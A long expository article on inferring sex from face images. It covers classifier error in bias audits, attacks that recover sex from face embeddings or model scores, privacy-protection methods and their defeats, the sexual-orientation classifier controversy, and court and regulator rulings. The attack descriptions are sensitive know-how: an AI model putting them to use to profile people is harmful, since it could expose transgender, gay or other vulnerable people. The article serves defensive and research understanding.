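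The same check gives much weaker support to the paper's more detailed results. In occupations that women have historically dominated, such as teaching and hairdressing, DeepFace labelled 57.6 per cent of the people as men. With an error rate of 14 per cent, the true majority could be women. Gupta and Brown also report that men made up 81.0 per cent of the images from one version, SDXL, and 70.1 per cent of those from its successor. The 50 images probably included about a dozen from each version, and perhaps three from each showed women, which is far too few to tell whether DeepFace does worse on women generated by SDXL.

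They flag 16 of their 80 combinations of occupation and generator as too close to call because the share was within 9.8 percentage points of half. That margin is the sampling error for 100 images and does not account for classifier errors. They also set DeepFace to return a label even when it cannot find a face, so it would still label a construction worker seen from behind as a man or a woman.

A second kind of check uses prompts that name the sex. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* audits how emotion words change the people that image generators depict. The researchers prompted their eight generators for faces of a stated sex, race and age, such as "a young Asian female", and compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. They repeated this for six emotions, with 4,000 faces for each. FairFace's label matched the stated sex at least 97 per cent of the time for every emotion.

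Checking FairFace's accuracy separately for each emotion was the right design. The audit found that words such as "sad" and "angry" lead to more men, and a classifier that mistook sad women for men, but not happy women, could produce the same pattern. If FairFace mislabels at most 3 per cent of either sex under each emotion, its errors could change the measured share of men for any one emotion by at most 3 percentage points, and the difference between two emotions by at most 6. Any larger difference must come from the generators, provided that FairFace is also at least 97 per cent accurate for each sex and emotion on the audit's own images.

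Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, likewise compared FairFace's output with known labels. Their method changes the apparent sex and race of each person in a generated group separately. They also had 65 volunteers compare pairs of pictures made with and without the method, and the volunteers found the pictures made with it more diverse in 88.5 per cent of comparisons. This supports the claim that people can see the change that FairFace detects, although "diverse" covers race as well as sex.

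By FairFace's labels, the method reduced the more common sex's share of faces from about 80 to 75 per cent with one generator and from about 68 to 62 per cent with another. The classifier's error rates might differ before and after the method is applied, because the method pushes each face towards a particular sex and so may produce faces that are easier to label than the ones it replaces.

Finally, people can label a sample of the audited images without seeing the classifier's labels. Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators do this for 648 real web images. This check does not depend on a generator having followed its prompt, and annotators can say when they cannot tell.

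### Why a prompt that names the sex may give easy cases

Including the word "female" in a prompt can lead an image generator to draw features associated with women in its training images, such as long hair or make-up. The prompt "a sad person" lacks this cue, so the generator may draw a face that could be a woman's or a man's. A classifier tested on images from gendered prompts may therefore seem more accurate than it is on images from neutral prompts, which are the images most audits count.

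Suppose, as a made-up example, that a classifier labels 99 per cent of clear faces correctly and 75 per cent of ambiguous ones. If 2 per cent of the faces from prompts that name a sex are ambiguous, its accuracy on those faces will be 98.5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the faces from neutral prompts are ambiguous, its accuracy on them will be only 94.2 per cent. An auditor who relied on the first figure would expect about 15 errors in 1,000 images from neutral prompts, but there would be about 58.

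The generator's mistakes have the opposite effect, because each one is counted as a classifier error. Having people label a few hundred images from the neutral prompts avoids both problems. It also shows how many faces are ambiguous, which neither the prompt nor a classifier with two outputs can record.

### A test of balance that allows for error

Real datasets raise the same problem of counting, except that the people in them do have a sex and a gender identity. Lafargue and colleagues proposed a statistical test for whether a dataset is balanced that allows for the classifier's mistakes. For sex, it works as follows:

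1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images that people have labelled.
2. Replace a random share of the inferred labels, equal to the error rate, with the results of coin flips.
3. Test whether the resulting share of women differs from half.
4. Repeat many times and take the median p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the dataset were really balanced.)

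They ran three standard tests this way and used the majority result. On both datasets, 1,500 photographs from CelebA and 10,000 generated faces, the tests rejected the hypothesis that there were equal numbers of women and men. This result held regardless of how many images people had labelled by hand, and with or without the coin flips. Across sex, age and skin type together, the coin flips made the audit more lenient. It accepted that a group was fairly represented in 20 of 135 cases with them, compared with 6 without.

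The adjustment is small. If FairFace is 94.46 per cent accurate and labels 42 per cent of the faces as women, replacing 5.54 per cent of the labels with coin flips raises the share to 42.4 per cent. CLEAM would instead lower it to 41 per cent if FairFace had the same error rate for women and men, because random errors make a dataset look more balanced than it is. The coin flips add more random errors, which makes the test less likely to detect an imbalance and does not improve the estimate.

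They also do not protect against errors that fall mainly on one sex. Suppose that exactly half of 10,000 people are women, and the classifier mislabels 8 per cent of the women and 3 per cent of the men. Its accuracy is 94.5 per cent, and it measures the share of women as 47.5 per cent. After the coin flips the share is about 47.6 per cent, and the test would reject balance with a p-value of a few in a million, even though the whole difference comes from the classifier.

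Lafargue and colleagues also test whether women and men in a dataset have the same mix of ages and skin types. To do this, they swap some of the inferred sex labels and replace some of the other inferred labels with human ones. This test can accept equality too readily. In a set of 10,000 generated faces, FairFace classified 69 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men as being in their twenties, yet the audit concluded that age did not differ by sex. The researchers acknowledge that the test tends to do this, and say that they did not want false alarms to discourage people from using it.

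Something may also be wrong with their CelebA sample. Their average ages for women, men and everyone are consistent with each other only if about a third of the sample is women. Women make up about 58 per cent of CelebA as a whole, and a random sample of 1,500 should come within a few points of that.

### The people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues made the largest count so far, labelling nearly 200 million boxes around people in the LAION-400M web images. They labelled about 42 per cent of the boxes "male", 35 per cent "female", and the remaining 23 per cent "mixed" or "unclear". Only 17 per cent of the images showed both men and women.

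The difference of 7 points is smaller than some of the classifier's error rates (it was 90 per cent accurate on one test collection), so its accuracy alone is not enough to establish that men outnumber women in these images. For the numbers to be equal, about 7 million of the boxes labelled "male", or one in twelve, would have to contain women. This is very unlikely, because the annotators found no women labelled as men among the 648 images, and a rate of one in twelve should have produced several.

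Their disagreements with the classifier were over boxes they marked "unclear" or "mixed". Some of the "unclear" boxes showed people who were mostly hidden. For the "mixed" boxes, the disagreement was over whether to count small figures in the background.

These cases could affect the comparison if they fall unevenly between the two labels. If the classifier tends to label half-hidden people "male", it will overcount men even if it never mistakes a visible woman for a man. About a sixth of the boxes labelled "male" would have to be unclear, and none of those labelled "female", for the whole difference to disappear. That seems a lot, but a smaller imbalance could account for part of the difference. A classifier forced to choose between two labels would have had to assign a sex to all 46 million remaining boxes, which would have hidden the problem entirely.

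The detector that draws the boxes also makes mistakes. An annotator checked 200 images and found that 10 per cent had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5 per cent had at least one person without a box. Girrbach and colleagues tested the detector on other collections and found no systematic difference between women and men. The count also leaves out people in the distance, because their boxes were too small to label reliably.

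They used the labels to study where the biases of image models come from. For each of thousands of words, mostly occupations and social roles, they took the captioned images that matched the word and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then compared these shares with the associations that models had learned. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women. A linear fit between the two sets of shares explained about 64 per cent of the variation between words.

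Shared labelling errors could have raised that figure. The model that labelled the Stable Diffusion images was also one of the three whose agreement supplied the training labels for the LAION classifier. If both tend to classify a half-hidden person in overalls as a man, the share of women among "plumber" images will be too low in both the Stable Diffusion and LAION counts, and the match will look closer than it is. Shared errors are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the result for CLIP was similar (57 to 71 per cent) and came from comparing words directly with several sets of images.

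### How large an imbalance has to be

If a set of images is exactly half women and half men, the share of women that a classifier measures will differ from 50 per cent by half the difference between its error rates for women and for men. This table shows that deviation for classifiers that Teo and colleagues used.

| Classifier | Women labelled as men (%) | Men labelled as women (%) | Measured share of women when half are women (%) |
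|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.2 | 2.5 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 47.8 |
| VGG-16 | 19.9 | 8.1 | 44.1 |

Sampling error adds about 3 percentage points of uncertainty either way with 1,000 images, so a share measured with the ResNet-18 is consistent with a balanced generator only if it falls between about 45 and 51 per cent.

Auditors often know only a classifier's overall accuracy. A measured share of women or men is off by at most the share of images the classifier gets wrong, so 97 per cent accuracy on the images in question means an error of at most 3 points. With 1,000 images, a measured share below 44 or above 56 per cent indicates a real imbalance. If the 97 per cent comes from photographs and accuracy on the generated faces might be as low as 94.5 per cent, as it was for FairFace, the limits widen to about 41 and 59 per cent. They widen much further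 for prompts that produce unusual faces, so the auditor has to measure the error rates for those faces directly.

These limits apply only to the question of whether one sex outnumbers the other. When measuring how rare the rarer sex is, classifier error matters more as the imbalance grows. Suppose a generator draws one woman among every 100 programmers. CLIP, which labels 2.5 per cent of men as women, would measure the share of women as 3.5 per cent, more than three times the true share. In 1,000 images it would label about 35 people as women, of whom 10 would actually be women. That is few enough for a person to check every image labelled "woman" and count the women by hand.

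## What accurate inference reveals about a person

Most people's sex is obvious to anyone who sees them, so a user usually learns nothing new from a classifier that labels one clear photograph. Inference can provide new information when software sorts many photographs at once, when a person has chosen not to state their sex, when the photographs are old, or when there is no photograph.

Meden, Peer and colleagues (2021) note that people upload billions of face images and videos to social media every month. A person labelling one face per second for eight hours a day would need about 19 years to label the 200 million boxes that Girrbach and colleagues counted. Software that labels a year of camera footage from outside a clinic can produce a list of every woman who went in, while a passer-by would see only a woman who happened to enter at that moment.

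When people leave the "gender" field of an account blank, a classifier can fill it in from a profile photograph without their knowledge. Leaving sex out of a dataset does not keep it secret either. Bharti and colleagues' network inferred it from chest X-rays with an error rate of 2.3 per cent.

For a transgender person, the sensitive fact is often their history rather than their current appearance. Suppose a company compares the stated gender of a million users, 3,000 of them transgender, with the gender a classifier infers. If the two differ for 20 per cent of the transgender users (about the average in Scheuerman and colleagues' test) and 2 per cent of everyone else, the comparison flags 600 transgender people and about 19,900 others. A single mismatch is therefore poor evidence that someone is transgender, although treating mismatches as evidence could put thousands of people under suspicion.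 A dated series of photographs reveals much more. If the classifier labels nearly all of a person's older pictures "man" and nearly all the recent ones "woman", random error is an unlikely explanation.

### From a photograph, an embedding or a score

An attribute inference attack is an attempt to learn a person's undisclosed attribute from data, embeddings or model outputs. The simplest kind needs only a photograph of the person and an ordinary attribute classifier, which is correct about 95 to 99 per cent of the time for most people. An attacker can also tolerate missing labels that would ruin an audit. Someone looking for women to harass, for example, can ignore every uncertain label.

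Face recognition systems often store an embedding of each person instead of a photograph. In two widely used models, FaceNet and ArcFace, the embedding is a list of 128 and 512 numbers respectively, and nobody can tell a person's sex by looking at the numbers. An attacker who obtains such embeddings can run photographs of other people, labelled by sex, through the same model and train a small classifier to predict sex from the results. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CelebA, using different people for training and testing. Averaged over the two sexes, accuracy was 98.9 per cent with FaceNet and 98.4 per cent with ArcFace, about as good as classifiers achieve from the photographs themselves. For the half of the predictions that the classifier was most confident about, accuracy was 99.9 per cent.

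On a smaller collection, accuracy was still 98.3 per cent with FaceNet but only 83.9 per cent with ArcFace, which Terhörst and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of training data. The embeddings also revealed glasses, beards and lipstick, even though developers want recognition models to ignore such changeable features.

The third kind of attack uses only a model's outputs. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) attacked face recognition models they had trained on CelebA to recognise 250 women and 250 men. Their attacker can submit images and see the model's raw score for each of the 500 people, but has no name or photograph for any of them.

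The attacker takes photographs of strangers and uses an image generator to make a female-looking and a male-looking version of each. If the model tends to give the female-looking versions higher scores for person 17, person 17 is probably a woman. With 100 such pairs, the attack was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rival attack that used full access to the model's internals to reconstruct a typical face for each person made no mistakes about sex.

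Struppek and colleagues had removed photographs with inconsistent labels, which probably helped the attack. A product that returns only "recognised" or "not recognised" would also give an attacker less information. But training models to resist small, deliberate alterations to their input, a common security measure, made the leak worse. On a different dataset, the attack was 96.6 per cent accurate against models trained this way and 93.1 per cent against ordinary models. The researchers suggest that models trained this way rely more on features people can see, many of which indicate sex.

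### How fairness training changes the leak

The outputs of a smile detector can also reveal sex if the detector treats women and men differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the detector reported a smile for 590 of the women and 420 of the men. An attacker who sees only these outputs, and guesses "woman" for every reported smile and "man" otherwise, is right about 590 women and 580 men, or 58.5 per cent of people. With equal numbers of women and men and a yes/no output, the best possible accuracy is

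accuracy = 1/2 + (demographic parity gap) / 2

If the detector satisfies demographic parity, the attacker can do no better than a coin toss. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee this. A perfect smile detector satisfies equalized odds, but with the 20-point gap in that example, an attacker would still guess correctly 60 per cent of the time.

*DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) audits methods for making models fairer by testing whether an attack can still recover a protected attribute from a model's outputs. If it can, the method has not made the groups indistinguishable. The paper found that protection against these attacks varied greatly with the proportions of the groups in the data.

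In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately an attacker could infer sex with access to a model from both before and after fairness training. They trained smile detectors on CelebA images with nine times as many people of one sex as of the other, then used fairness training to reduce the resulting bias. The table shows the attack's accuracy on a balanced test set.

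| What the attacker sees | Biased model (%) | Fairer model (%) | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile scores | 56.5 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| Embeddings | 83.4 | 82.9 | 87.6 |

Fairness training reduced the attack on scores to guesswork, but comparing the models from before and after training revealed far more than either model alone, because the training had moved women's and men's scores in different directions. A score of 0.62 might be equally common for both sexes, but a fall to 0.55 could be typical of one of them. An attacker could collect both scores by querying a service before and after an update. Tian and colleagues suggest that the attacker might even report a bias to prompt the update.

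The effect was sometimes small. With race classifiers tested on FairFace's photographs, comparing the scores raised accuracy only from 51.9 to 53.4 per cent. An attacker who has the photograph can do much better with an ordinary sex classifier, so the comparison matters most when they have only the stored scores, for example from a company's logs.

A developer can prevent the comparison by withholding the older model's scores. Returning only "smiling" or "not smiling" reveals less than returning a precise score. In one test, adding noise during training reduced the accuracy of the two-model attack to 57.3 per cent when it used scores and 67.1 per cent when it used embeddings, but it also made the smile detector less accurate.

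### Hiding sex while keeping identity

Some researchers have tried to alter photographs so that software can still recognise the person but cannot infer their sex. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) trains a network to alter the image so that a sex classifier misclassifies it but a face recognition model gives it nearly the same embedding as the original. The altering network also receives an average face of the opposite sex, so whoever runs it must already know the person's sex.

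The researchers tested the altered images with software they had not used in training. A commercial classifier's error rate on CelebA rose from 2.2 to 13.6 per cent, so it still labelled most people correctly. On another collection, the error rate of a free research program rose from 33.4 to 72.5 per cent. An error rate of 50 per cent gives the best protection. Above that, an attacker can do better by reversing every answer, and here would be right 72.5 per cent of the time, more often than the program was on the original photographs.

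Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019), in *FlowSAN*, came much closer to that by passing each image through several such networks in turn. With three networks, the average error rate of six sex classifiers rose from 10 to 49 per cent, but face recognition software matched only 61.9 per cent of genuine pairs of photographs, down from 76.3 per cent. With five networks, the matching rate fell to 35.4 per cent, and the sex classifiers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, so reversing their answers would give the correct sex more often than not.

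The six classifiers were new to the system, but Mirjalili and colleagues do not describe training any of them on altered images. An attacker could run the same software on labelled photographs and train a classifier on the output. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues argue that researchers should always test against an attacker who knows the method and adapts to it, as cryptographers do. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) tried to undo several image-altering methods and recovered a good deal of the hidden information from all of them. Newer work such as *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (2024) produces more natural-looking pictures, but this does not show that the hidden information would be safe from an adapted attack.

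The clearest test of adaptation is *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021), which examined two methods of hiding a person's sex in face embeddings. PFRNet is a network designed to separate information about sex from information about identity. PE-MIU cuts each embedding into small blocks and shuffles them. Both methods' developers had reported that sex classifiers did little better than chance on the protected embeddings.

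Osorio-Roig and colleagues first retrained simple classifiers on protected embeddings from one collection of faces and tested them on another. They then tried an attack that needs no training. The attacker protects the embeddings of some labelled faces in the same way, finds the ones most similar to the target's, and guesses the more common sex among them. The table shows average results across pairs of collections, using the best classifier for each pair.

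| Attack | PFRNet (% correct) | PE-MIU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on unprotected embeddings | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Classifier retrained on protected embeddings | 76.3 | 62.8 |
| Comparison with similar faces | 79.5 | 89.0 |

Neither method fully stopped retrained classifiers from inferring sex. PE-MIU did fairly well against these classifiers but failed badly against the comparison attack. A face recognition system has to give similar faces high similarity scores, and a person's closest lookalikes are usually of the same sex, so a method that preserves those scores will tend to preserve evidence of sex.

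*Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (2020) describes a method designed to resist an attacker who adapts. The method stores random information about what a person's embedding is not, instead of the embedding itself. But Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, note that training a network to defeat a simulated attacker, as many hiding methods do, gives no guarantee about the worst case. Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest protecting the whole embedding, for example with encryption that allows comparisons without revealing its contents. This doesn't try to separate sex from identity, so it avoids the problem that defeated the other two methods.

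### The case for weak labels

Zhu and colleagues propose protecting people in an audit by deliberately making the inferred labels unreliable. The auditor runs a sex classifier and then flips each label with probability 0.4. If the classifier is perfect, the stored label is "woman" with probability 0.6 for a woman and 0.4 for a man.

Differential privacy, a standard way to quantify this kind of protection, limits how much more likely any stored label can be for one sex than for the other:

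Pr(label | woman) / Pr(label | man) ≤ e^ε, and the same with "woman" and "man" exchanged

Here the largest ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the privacy parameter ε is ln(1.5), about 0.41. An attacker who starts with even odds can be at most 60 per cent sure of a person's sex after seeing the label. If the label were wrong at random only 3 per cent of the time, ε would be about 3.5 and the attacker could be 97 per cent sure.

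An auditor can still estimate a gap between the groups because the flips are random and their rate is known. If there are equal numbers of women and men, flipping 40 per cent of the labels shrinks every measured gap to a fifth of its true size, so a 10-point gap appears as 2 points, and multiplying by five recovers it. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CelebA, flipping labels at this rate left the uncorrected equal opportunity gap off by 78 per cent. Their three-classifier correction reduced the error to between 6 and 11 per cent.

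Multiplying by five also multiplies the sampling error. With 10,000 smiling faces, the usual margin of error grows from about 1.7 points either way to about 8.5. The auditor would need about 250,000 faces to bring it back to 1.7.

The privacy guarantee depends on how the labels became unreliable. A poor classifier that is right about 60 per cent of people may still be right about some of them nearly every time, and those people get little protection. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires enough uncertainty about every individual, so they flip labels at random. The auditor must flip each person's label only once, because someone who could obtain 25 freshly flipped labels for the same person and take the majority would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

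Even then, the noise protects only the stored label. Anyone who has the photographs can run the original classifier again or use a better one, so weak labels do little to restrain the company that owns the photographs. They are useful when an outside analyst receives the labels without the photographs, or when the table of labels might leak.

### Keeping labels inside the audit

An auditor who needs more precision can keep accurate labels but limit who sees them and for how long. An equal opportunity audit of a smile detector needs only four numbers: how many smiling people labelled "woman" the detector found and missed, and the same for those labelled "man". The auditor can delete the individual labels after counting. This protects against later leaks and stops other teams from reusing the labels, but makes the audit harder to check. An auditor who plans to correct the result with a sample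 of people whose true sex is known has to keep the labels until the correction is done.

Reporting only totals keeps individual labels from readers of the audit, but this can fail when groups are small or the auditor publishes totals often. If a company reports 412 women in its staff photographs on Monday and 413 on Tuesday, after one person joined, it has revealed that person's inferred sex. A minimum group size, less frequent reports and a little random noise in the totals all reduce this risk.

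A separate auditor can withhold the labels from the company, as Airbnb's outside partner did, but another organisation then receives the names and photographs. Sending embeddings rather than photographs would not solve this, since they reveal sex almost as well and can also identify people. The company could instead run the auditor's software on a restricted machine that releases only the four totals.

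Combining a separate auditor with prompt deletion probably protects people better than weak labels do, and reduces precision much less. These arrangements can all keep an audit from leaving behind a list of everyone's inferred sex, but none of them can stop a determined company that has the photographs from inferring sex itself.

### Visible attributes and hidden ones

Papers on face privacy sometimes list sex alongside attributes that nobody can see. *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* names gender, age, ethnicity, sexual orientation and health as information that software can obtain from a face. *Beyond Identity* cites research in which a classifier used embeddings to predict traits such as "impulsive" and "anxious". The labels in that research came from raters' judgments of the faces, so the classifier predicted whether a person looked anxious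 to the raters, not whether the person was anxious.

The best-known claim about a hidden attribute comes from Wang and Kosinski, who released *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images* in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2018. They used 35,326 photographs of white users of an American dating site, half of them gay and half straight, and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they sought. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the photographs. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For pairs of women, it was right 71 per cent of the time. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

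The 81 per cent is how often the classifier picked out the gay man from a pair in which exactly one was gay, not the share of men it would label correctly. Labelling one man at a time is harder. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, 81 per cent on pairs corresponds to labelling about 73 per cent of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, the classifier would then label about 37 gay men and 255 straight men as gay, so about seven in eight of the men it labelled gay would be straight. More photographs and a stricter cut-off reduce this error. In Wang and Kosinski's example, with at least five photographs of each man and 70 gay men in 1,000, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men were gay.

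Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, argued that grooming and choice of photograph could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about habits such as wearing make-up or glasses. They then paired each lesbian with a straight woman and guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, tossing a coin if both gave the same answer. This was right for 63 per cent of pairs. Six more yes/no questions raised the figure to 70 per cent, almost the same as Wang and Kosinski's classifier.

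Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating sites. The classifier was 68 per cent accurate for men and 77 per cent for women, whereas the original was more accurate for men. Changing a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position made little difference to the predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63 and 72 per cent, so much of the information must come from brightness and colour, which depend on the picture as well as the face. Leuner left open how much of the accuracy was due to facial structure. A later study by Dawei Wang (2022), *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, also suggests that how people present themselves plays a part.

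Researchers have replicated the effect but have not settled what causes it. There is good evidence that dating photographs contain some information about sexual orientation, but much weaker evidence that software could infer it from a stranger's face on a security camera. People choose dating photographs to attract particular partners, and those choices may reveal something about their orientation.

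Sex, as face datasets record it, is visible in the photograph, but a classifier for sexual orientation has to rely on habits and other cues that may differ between countries, age groups and websites. Such a classifier can do harm despite its low accuracy. In a country that punishes homosexuality, it could endanger anyone it labels as gay, including the many straight people it mislabels.

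## Sex inference in products and its treatment in law

An audit uses only a few totals, but a product may act on each person's label, for example by refusing them entry or choosing which advertisement they see. Errors that barely affect an audit can therefore harm thousands of people when a product acts on them.

### A 2 per cent error rate among a million people

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men, and a company runs it on a million people, half of them women. It would mislabel 20,000 people. If the company uses the labels only to compare how well another model works for the two sexes, and the classifier's errors are independent of that model's errors, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.6.

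The same errors matter much more to a women-only service that uses the labels to decide who may join. Most of its applicants will probably be women, say 950,000 of the million:

| Applicants | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 women | 931,000 | 19,000 |
| 50,000 men | 1,000 | 49,000 |

Only about one member in 930 is a man, but the service wrongly turns away 19,000 women. They make up 28 per cent of the people it refuses, even though the classifier is 98 per cent accurate.

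The service could move the threshold to accept more borderline faces. If it then refused 0.2 per cent of women and accepted 10 per cent of men, it would turn away 1,900 women and let in 5,000 men. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the classifier's accuracy does not measure.

The average also does not show which women make up the 19,000. In the test by Scheuerman and colleagues, commercial services labelled about 13 per cent of the photographs under #transwoman as male. If 3,000 applicants were transgender women, the service would refuse about 380 of them at that rate, compared with 60 at the average rate of 2 per cent.

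Repeated checks raise the chance that a woman is wrongly refused. If the service asked for a new selfie at every login, and errors were independent from one photograph to the next, a woman who logged in ten times would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one refusal. In practice, errors probably cluster on certain faces, so fewer women would ever be refused, but some would be refused nearly every time.

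A person could review the refusals. At ten seconds each, 68,000 photographs would take about 190 hours. But the reviewer works from the same photograph as the classifier and may repeat its error or make a different one.

### The Giggle app

Giggle was an Australian social networking app for women, founded by Sall Grover. New users uploaded a selfie, and software from Kairos, one of the companies in Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit, classified the face as a woman's or a man's. Grover testified that Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards letting people in. The trial judge at the Federal Court of Australia accepted this in 2024. Giggle's staff could review accepted selfies later, and they blocked a substantial number of users.

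Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, joined Giggle in February 2021. Queensland had issued her a birth certificate that recorded her sex as female. Kairos's software accepted her selfie, and she used the app for some months until Giggle blocked her, probably in September. Grover did not remember blocking her, but the judge found that Grover had most likely looked at the selfie and quickly decided that it showed a man. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join, and the judge thought a backlog of selfies might explain the delay.

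Tickle uploaded the photograph herself, and she testified that the app had told her both Kairos's software and a person would assess it. The dispute was therefore about her exclusion, not about secret collection of her image.

In principle, Giggle could correct mistakes. Grover said that she rechecked the selfies of refused users who wrote in, admitted those who appeared female and asked for another photograph if she was unsure. But messages that blocked users sent through the app never arrived, and staff deleted or ignored many emails, most of which Grover described as abuse from men. Grover answered the first of Tickle's eight emails and later tried to call her, but Tickle never regained access.

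Grover and Giggle argued that only sex at birth determines whether someone is a woman, that sex can never change, and that Tickle was therefore a man. They rejected the term "cisgender", which refers to people whose gender identity matches the sex registered at their birth. They also argued that the app was a lawful "special measure" to promote equality between women and men. Tickle argued that she is a woman, as her birth certificate records, and that Giggle had discriminated against her by requiring users to be, or to look like, cisgender women.

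The trial judge found indirect discrimination, which means imposing a condition that disadvantages a protected group. Requiring users to look like cisgender women in a photograph disadvantaged transgender women. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. The judge rejected that claim because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. He awarded her A$10,000.

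Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* that the discrimination was direct. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance, and the judges held that the discriminator need not know that the person is transgender. Grover and Giggle had therefore discriminated against Tickle twice, by blocking her because of how she looked in her selfie and by refusing to readmit her. The judges raised the award to A$20,000.

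The change from indirect to direct discrimination matters to other companies because, under the Act, a company can defend indirect discrimination by proving that the condition it imposed is reasonable, but it cannot use this defence for direct discrimination. The "special measure" argument also failed, because a measure meant to promote equality between women and men does not excuse discrimination on the ground of gender identity.

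The appeal judges did not settle what "sex" means, finding it unnecessary to decide whether the trial judge was right that a person's sex can change under the Act. They also did not rule out every women-only service. In its summary of the case, the Federal Court of Australia stressed that nobody had relied on the Act's general exemptions, and that organisations can also apply for their own exemption. One of the general exemptions covers services that, by their nature, can be offered only to one sex.

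The litigation ended on 10 September 2026, when the High Court of Australia declined to hear Grover's appeal in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), leaving the findings of discrimination intact (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*). Grover had taken the app offline in August 2022 and said she would not reopen it unless it could lawfully exclude everyone she considers male.

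A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this dispute. Kairos's software gave Tickle the label that matched her gender identity and her legal sex. Giggle wanted to select by sex at birth, which a photograph cannot establish, and a human reviewer then overrode the software's label after judging Tickle's appearance herself. The ruling probably applies to automated refusals as well. If a human reviewer's ignorance that an applicant is transgender is no defence, a company could hardly argue that its classifier lacked that information.

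### Advertising screens in São Paulo's metro

ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras in seven stations. The digital rights group Access Now explained in an expert opinion on the case that software from AdMobilize detected the faces of people who looked at the screens and inferred their gender, age and emotions. ViaQuatro also used the system to measure how long people paid attention.

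ViaQuatro did not tell passengers or ask for their consent. Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued in 2018, and a judge soon ordered the company to switch off the cameras and cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro argued that it detected faces but did not recognise anyone, stored no images, and produced only anonymous statistics.

A first-instance judge of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021) ruled against ViaQuatro on two grounds. First, the company had not proved its account of the system. It never asked for an expert to examine the actual equipment, and relied instead on a report from another lawsuit, whose expert had tested identical devices. Second, the collection would have been unlawful even if that account were true, because the company had used passengers' images for commercial purposes without their knowledge. The judge added that many passengers were children, whose images have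 special protection in Brazil.

She also wrote that even face detection without identification "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazilian law treats as sensitive. Access Now said the ruling would protect about 350,000 passers-by and called it a precedent that automated gender recognition involves processing biometric data. The judge's wording was more tentative, and the ruling does not bind courts outside Brazil.

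Idec asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages. The judge awarded R$100,000, partly because there was no proof that ViaQuatro had shared the images or kept them permanently. She also barred the company from collecting passengers' images with this equipment unless it first clearly informed the passengers and obtained their consent. According to Idec (2023), an appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023, and the company could still appeal at the time.

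### Cameras in Canadian shopping centres

In 2018 Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping centres, used cameras to infer the age and gender of people standing in front of its digital maps. The cameras sat behind protective glass at the edge of each screen, where few visitors would notice them. The system ran in 12 centres from the end of May to the end of July, after a test in 2017. The public learned of the system when a visitor in Calgary photographed a malfunctioning screen displaying the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and posted the picture on Reddit.

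The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), carried out with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, describes a system that briefly held an image of each face in memory, converted it into an embedding, and used the embedding to estimate the person's age range and gender. The company wanted to study foot traffic and visitor demographics. It maintained that the data were anonymous and that it was not collecting personal information.

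The company said it kept only the anonymous results. But investigators found about 5 million embeddings stored for no apparent purpose on a decommissioned server belonging to its supplier. They also found about 16 hours of video from the testing period, some of it with sound. They found no evidence that the company had used the embeddings to identify anyone.

Cadillac Fairview argued that visitors had consented through its privacy policy. The relevant passage was in the middle of the 5,000-word policy. Stickers at the entrances told visitors to request the policy from guest services, but an employee there was confused when investigators did so. The commissioners concluded that nobody using a map would expect it to analyse their face, and that the company should have obtained express opt-in consent.

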